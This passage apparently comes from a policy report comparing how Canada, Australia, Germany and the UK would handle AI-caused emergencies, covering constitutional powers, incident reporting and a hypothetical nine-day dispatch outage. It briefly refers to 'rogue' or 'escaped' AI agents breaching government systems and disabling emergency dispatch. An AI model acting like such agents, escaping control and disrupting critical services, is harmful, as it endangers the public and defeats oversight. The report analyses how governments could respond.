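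At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company had waited to get more facts. "It is better to inform even with partial information," he said, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had found no cases involving Australian government sites.

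The government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI supports, and hopes to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. It will have to decide whether states receive reports directly. Jha (2026) points out in *What does the OpenAI Medicare hack reveal about Australia's cyber security?* that no single body secures all of Australia's government websites, which is a good reason to send reports to more than one office.

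### Germany and Anhalt-Bitterfeld

Germany's 16 states (Länder) are responsible for disaster control. Their laws usually let the head of a district or the mayor of a large city declare a disaster. The authority in charge can generally require people to help or hand over equipment in return for compensation.

Article 35 of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, provides for outside help in three ways:

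- Federal and Land authorities must assist each other on request. This is the ordinary rule and does not require a disaster.
- After a natural disaster or an "especially grave accident", a Land may ask for police from other Länder, the Federal Police or the armed forces.
- If the danger covers more than one Land, the federal government may send federal police and soldiers without a request, and instruct Länder to lend their police. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the Länder, can end these measures at any time.

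Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has held that an "especially grave accident" can be caused deliberately, so officials could ask for help without first establishing whether criminals or escaped AI agents were responsible.

On 6 July 2021, ransomware disabled the administration's computers in Anhalt-Bitterfeld, a rural district of about 157,000 residents in Saxony-Anhalt. The district could no longer pay social benefits or register vehicles, and on 9 July it declared a disaster, the first in Germany over a cyberattack. The federal cyber agency (BSI) sent specialists, and the armed forces sent a small team under the ordinary rule on assistance. The district refused to pay the ransom. The disaster lasted 207 days, until 31 January 2022, far longer than any of the American ransomware responses described earlier.

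The case shows that a local government can declare a cyber disaster without waiting for a higher authority, and that federal specialists can help without taking over. It also shows that these measures do little to speed up repairs. A small administration with damaged backups or too few technicians may still need months to rebuild.

Of the four countries, only Germany is covered by an AI-specific law that specifies who receives incident reports. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include deaths and "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer could argue that a nine-day outage was reversible, or that the duty does not cover a model it has not yet put on the market.

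### The devolved United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's government can make temporary emergency regulations under Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, but it has no formal declaration like a governor's. The King normally makes the regulations on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them if arranging this would cause serious delay. The Act's definition of an emergency includes threats to human welfare from the disruption of communications or health services, so a dispatch failure should qualify. The regulations must be urgent and necessary, and existing law must be insufficient.

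Regulations made under these broad powers can requisition property and prohibit specified activities, which would include running an AI system in Britain. They lapse after 30 days, or after seven if Parliament does not approve them. No government appears to have used Part 2, even during the COVID-19 pandemic.

UK ministers must consult the Scottish or Welsh government, or Northern Ireland's first and deputy first ministers, before making regulations that affect their territory, unless the matter is urgent. Failing to consult does not invalidate the regulations. The devolved governments cannot make Part 2 regulations themselves, but they have a large part in ordinary preparation. Scottish and Welsh ministers set many of the planning rules for their local responders, while Northern Ireland relies mostly on arrangements outside the Act.

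Fire and ambulance services are devolved in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Policing is devolved in Scotland and Northern Ireland but not in Wales, and telecommunications and internet services are not devolved in any of the three. If a network failure prevented people in Scotland from calling ambulances, Scottish ministers would be responsible for the ambulance service but would have no power to regulate the network.

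BT answers 999 calls for the whole UK and passes them to local emergency services. On 25 June 2023, a fault at BT left nearly 14,000 calls unconnected. Ofcom, the UK-wide communications regulator, fined the company £17.5 million a year later. The devolved governments had no equivalent power over BT, although their own emergency services depended on it.

No UK law appears to require frontier developers to report AI incidents as such. A developer could voluntarily report one to the National Cyber Security Centre or the AI Security Institute, both UK government bodies. Either could then tell the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Ireland government, but that would be another step.

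### The test case in each country

Suppose the same agents disable dispatch systems in several parts of each country for nine days, while the developer remains in San Francisco. In every country, local officials could begin manual dispatch on day 1, but the response would then stall at different points depending on the country.

In **Canada**, provinces could declare emergencies at once, and Ottawa could consult them by telephone. But an order from either level of government would be hard to enforce against the developer, because its staff and computers would be in the United States. OpenAI's challenge to the privacy commissioner's order suggests that a dispute over records could easily last longer than the outage.

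**Australia's** response would stall while officials passed on the cause of the outage. If the developer emailed an agency on day 2 and the message moved as slowly as it did in September, the prime minister's office would learn the cause on day 11, two days after service returned. The real delay would probably be shorter, because officials would already be looking for an explanation. States might still be the last to hear, even though they run the ambulance services.

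In **Germany**, districts could easily declare disasters, but each would do so separately. Once the outage had spread to more than one state, the federal government could send soldiers without a request. Article 35 of the Basic Law gives it authority over police and troops, but not over a software company. Any AI incident report would go first to the EU's AI Office in Brussels, and a district would depend on that office and German authorities to pass it on.

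**The United Kingdom** could probably issue national orders fastest, but coordination between devolved services and UK-wide regulators would be its weak point. The Scottish Ambulance Service would know which emergency calls were failing, while Ofcom dealt with the network and the National Cyber Security Centre dealt with the developer. If nobody included Scottish officials in the discussions, the UK government could issue an order that stopped the agents but did nothing about the most urgent failures.

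### What American states can learn

Duties to consult seem to cause little delay. Canada's cabinet consulted the premiers and declared an emergency on the same day in 2022, and British ministers can skip consultation. In the Medicare case, OpenAI did not disclose the breach for 29 days after documenting it, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office. Neither delay came from a duty to consult a state. The evidence is thin, because no country has yet had to consult its regions during an AI emergency, but it supports spending more effort on fast reporting than on removing duties to consult.

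Germany's rule for central action is worth copying in part. Officials can check on day 1 whether a danger covers more than one Land, without knowing the cause or adding up losses. A similar American rule could start federal coordination automatically when the same failure hits, say, three states. The rule should only start coordination, not give the central government control of dispatch, because counties would know better which roads, hospitals and patients needed attention first.

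Tumbler Ridge is the best evidence for sending information to people with local knowledge, since the police had context that the company lacked. But a warning about one person's conversations raises serious privacy concerns that a warning about a server flaw mostly does not. A rule that made companies report every violent conversation would also overwhelm the police with false alarms.

The number of American states makes some of these arrangements hard to transfer. A Canadian prime minister can consult ten premiers in one call, and an Australian prime minister has only eight state and territory leaders to consult. Fifty governors could not all have a useful discussion on the first morning of an outage. The laws also rest on different constitutions. Canadian and British cabinets usually control a majority in parliament, so they can more easily get emergency measures confirmed or replace a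 law that works badly. Germany's federal government can instruct Länder to lend their police, which the American rule against commandeering state officials would forbid.

California also has an advantage over all of these countries because many of the leading developers are within reach of its own courts. British Columbia had to go to California to sue one.
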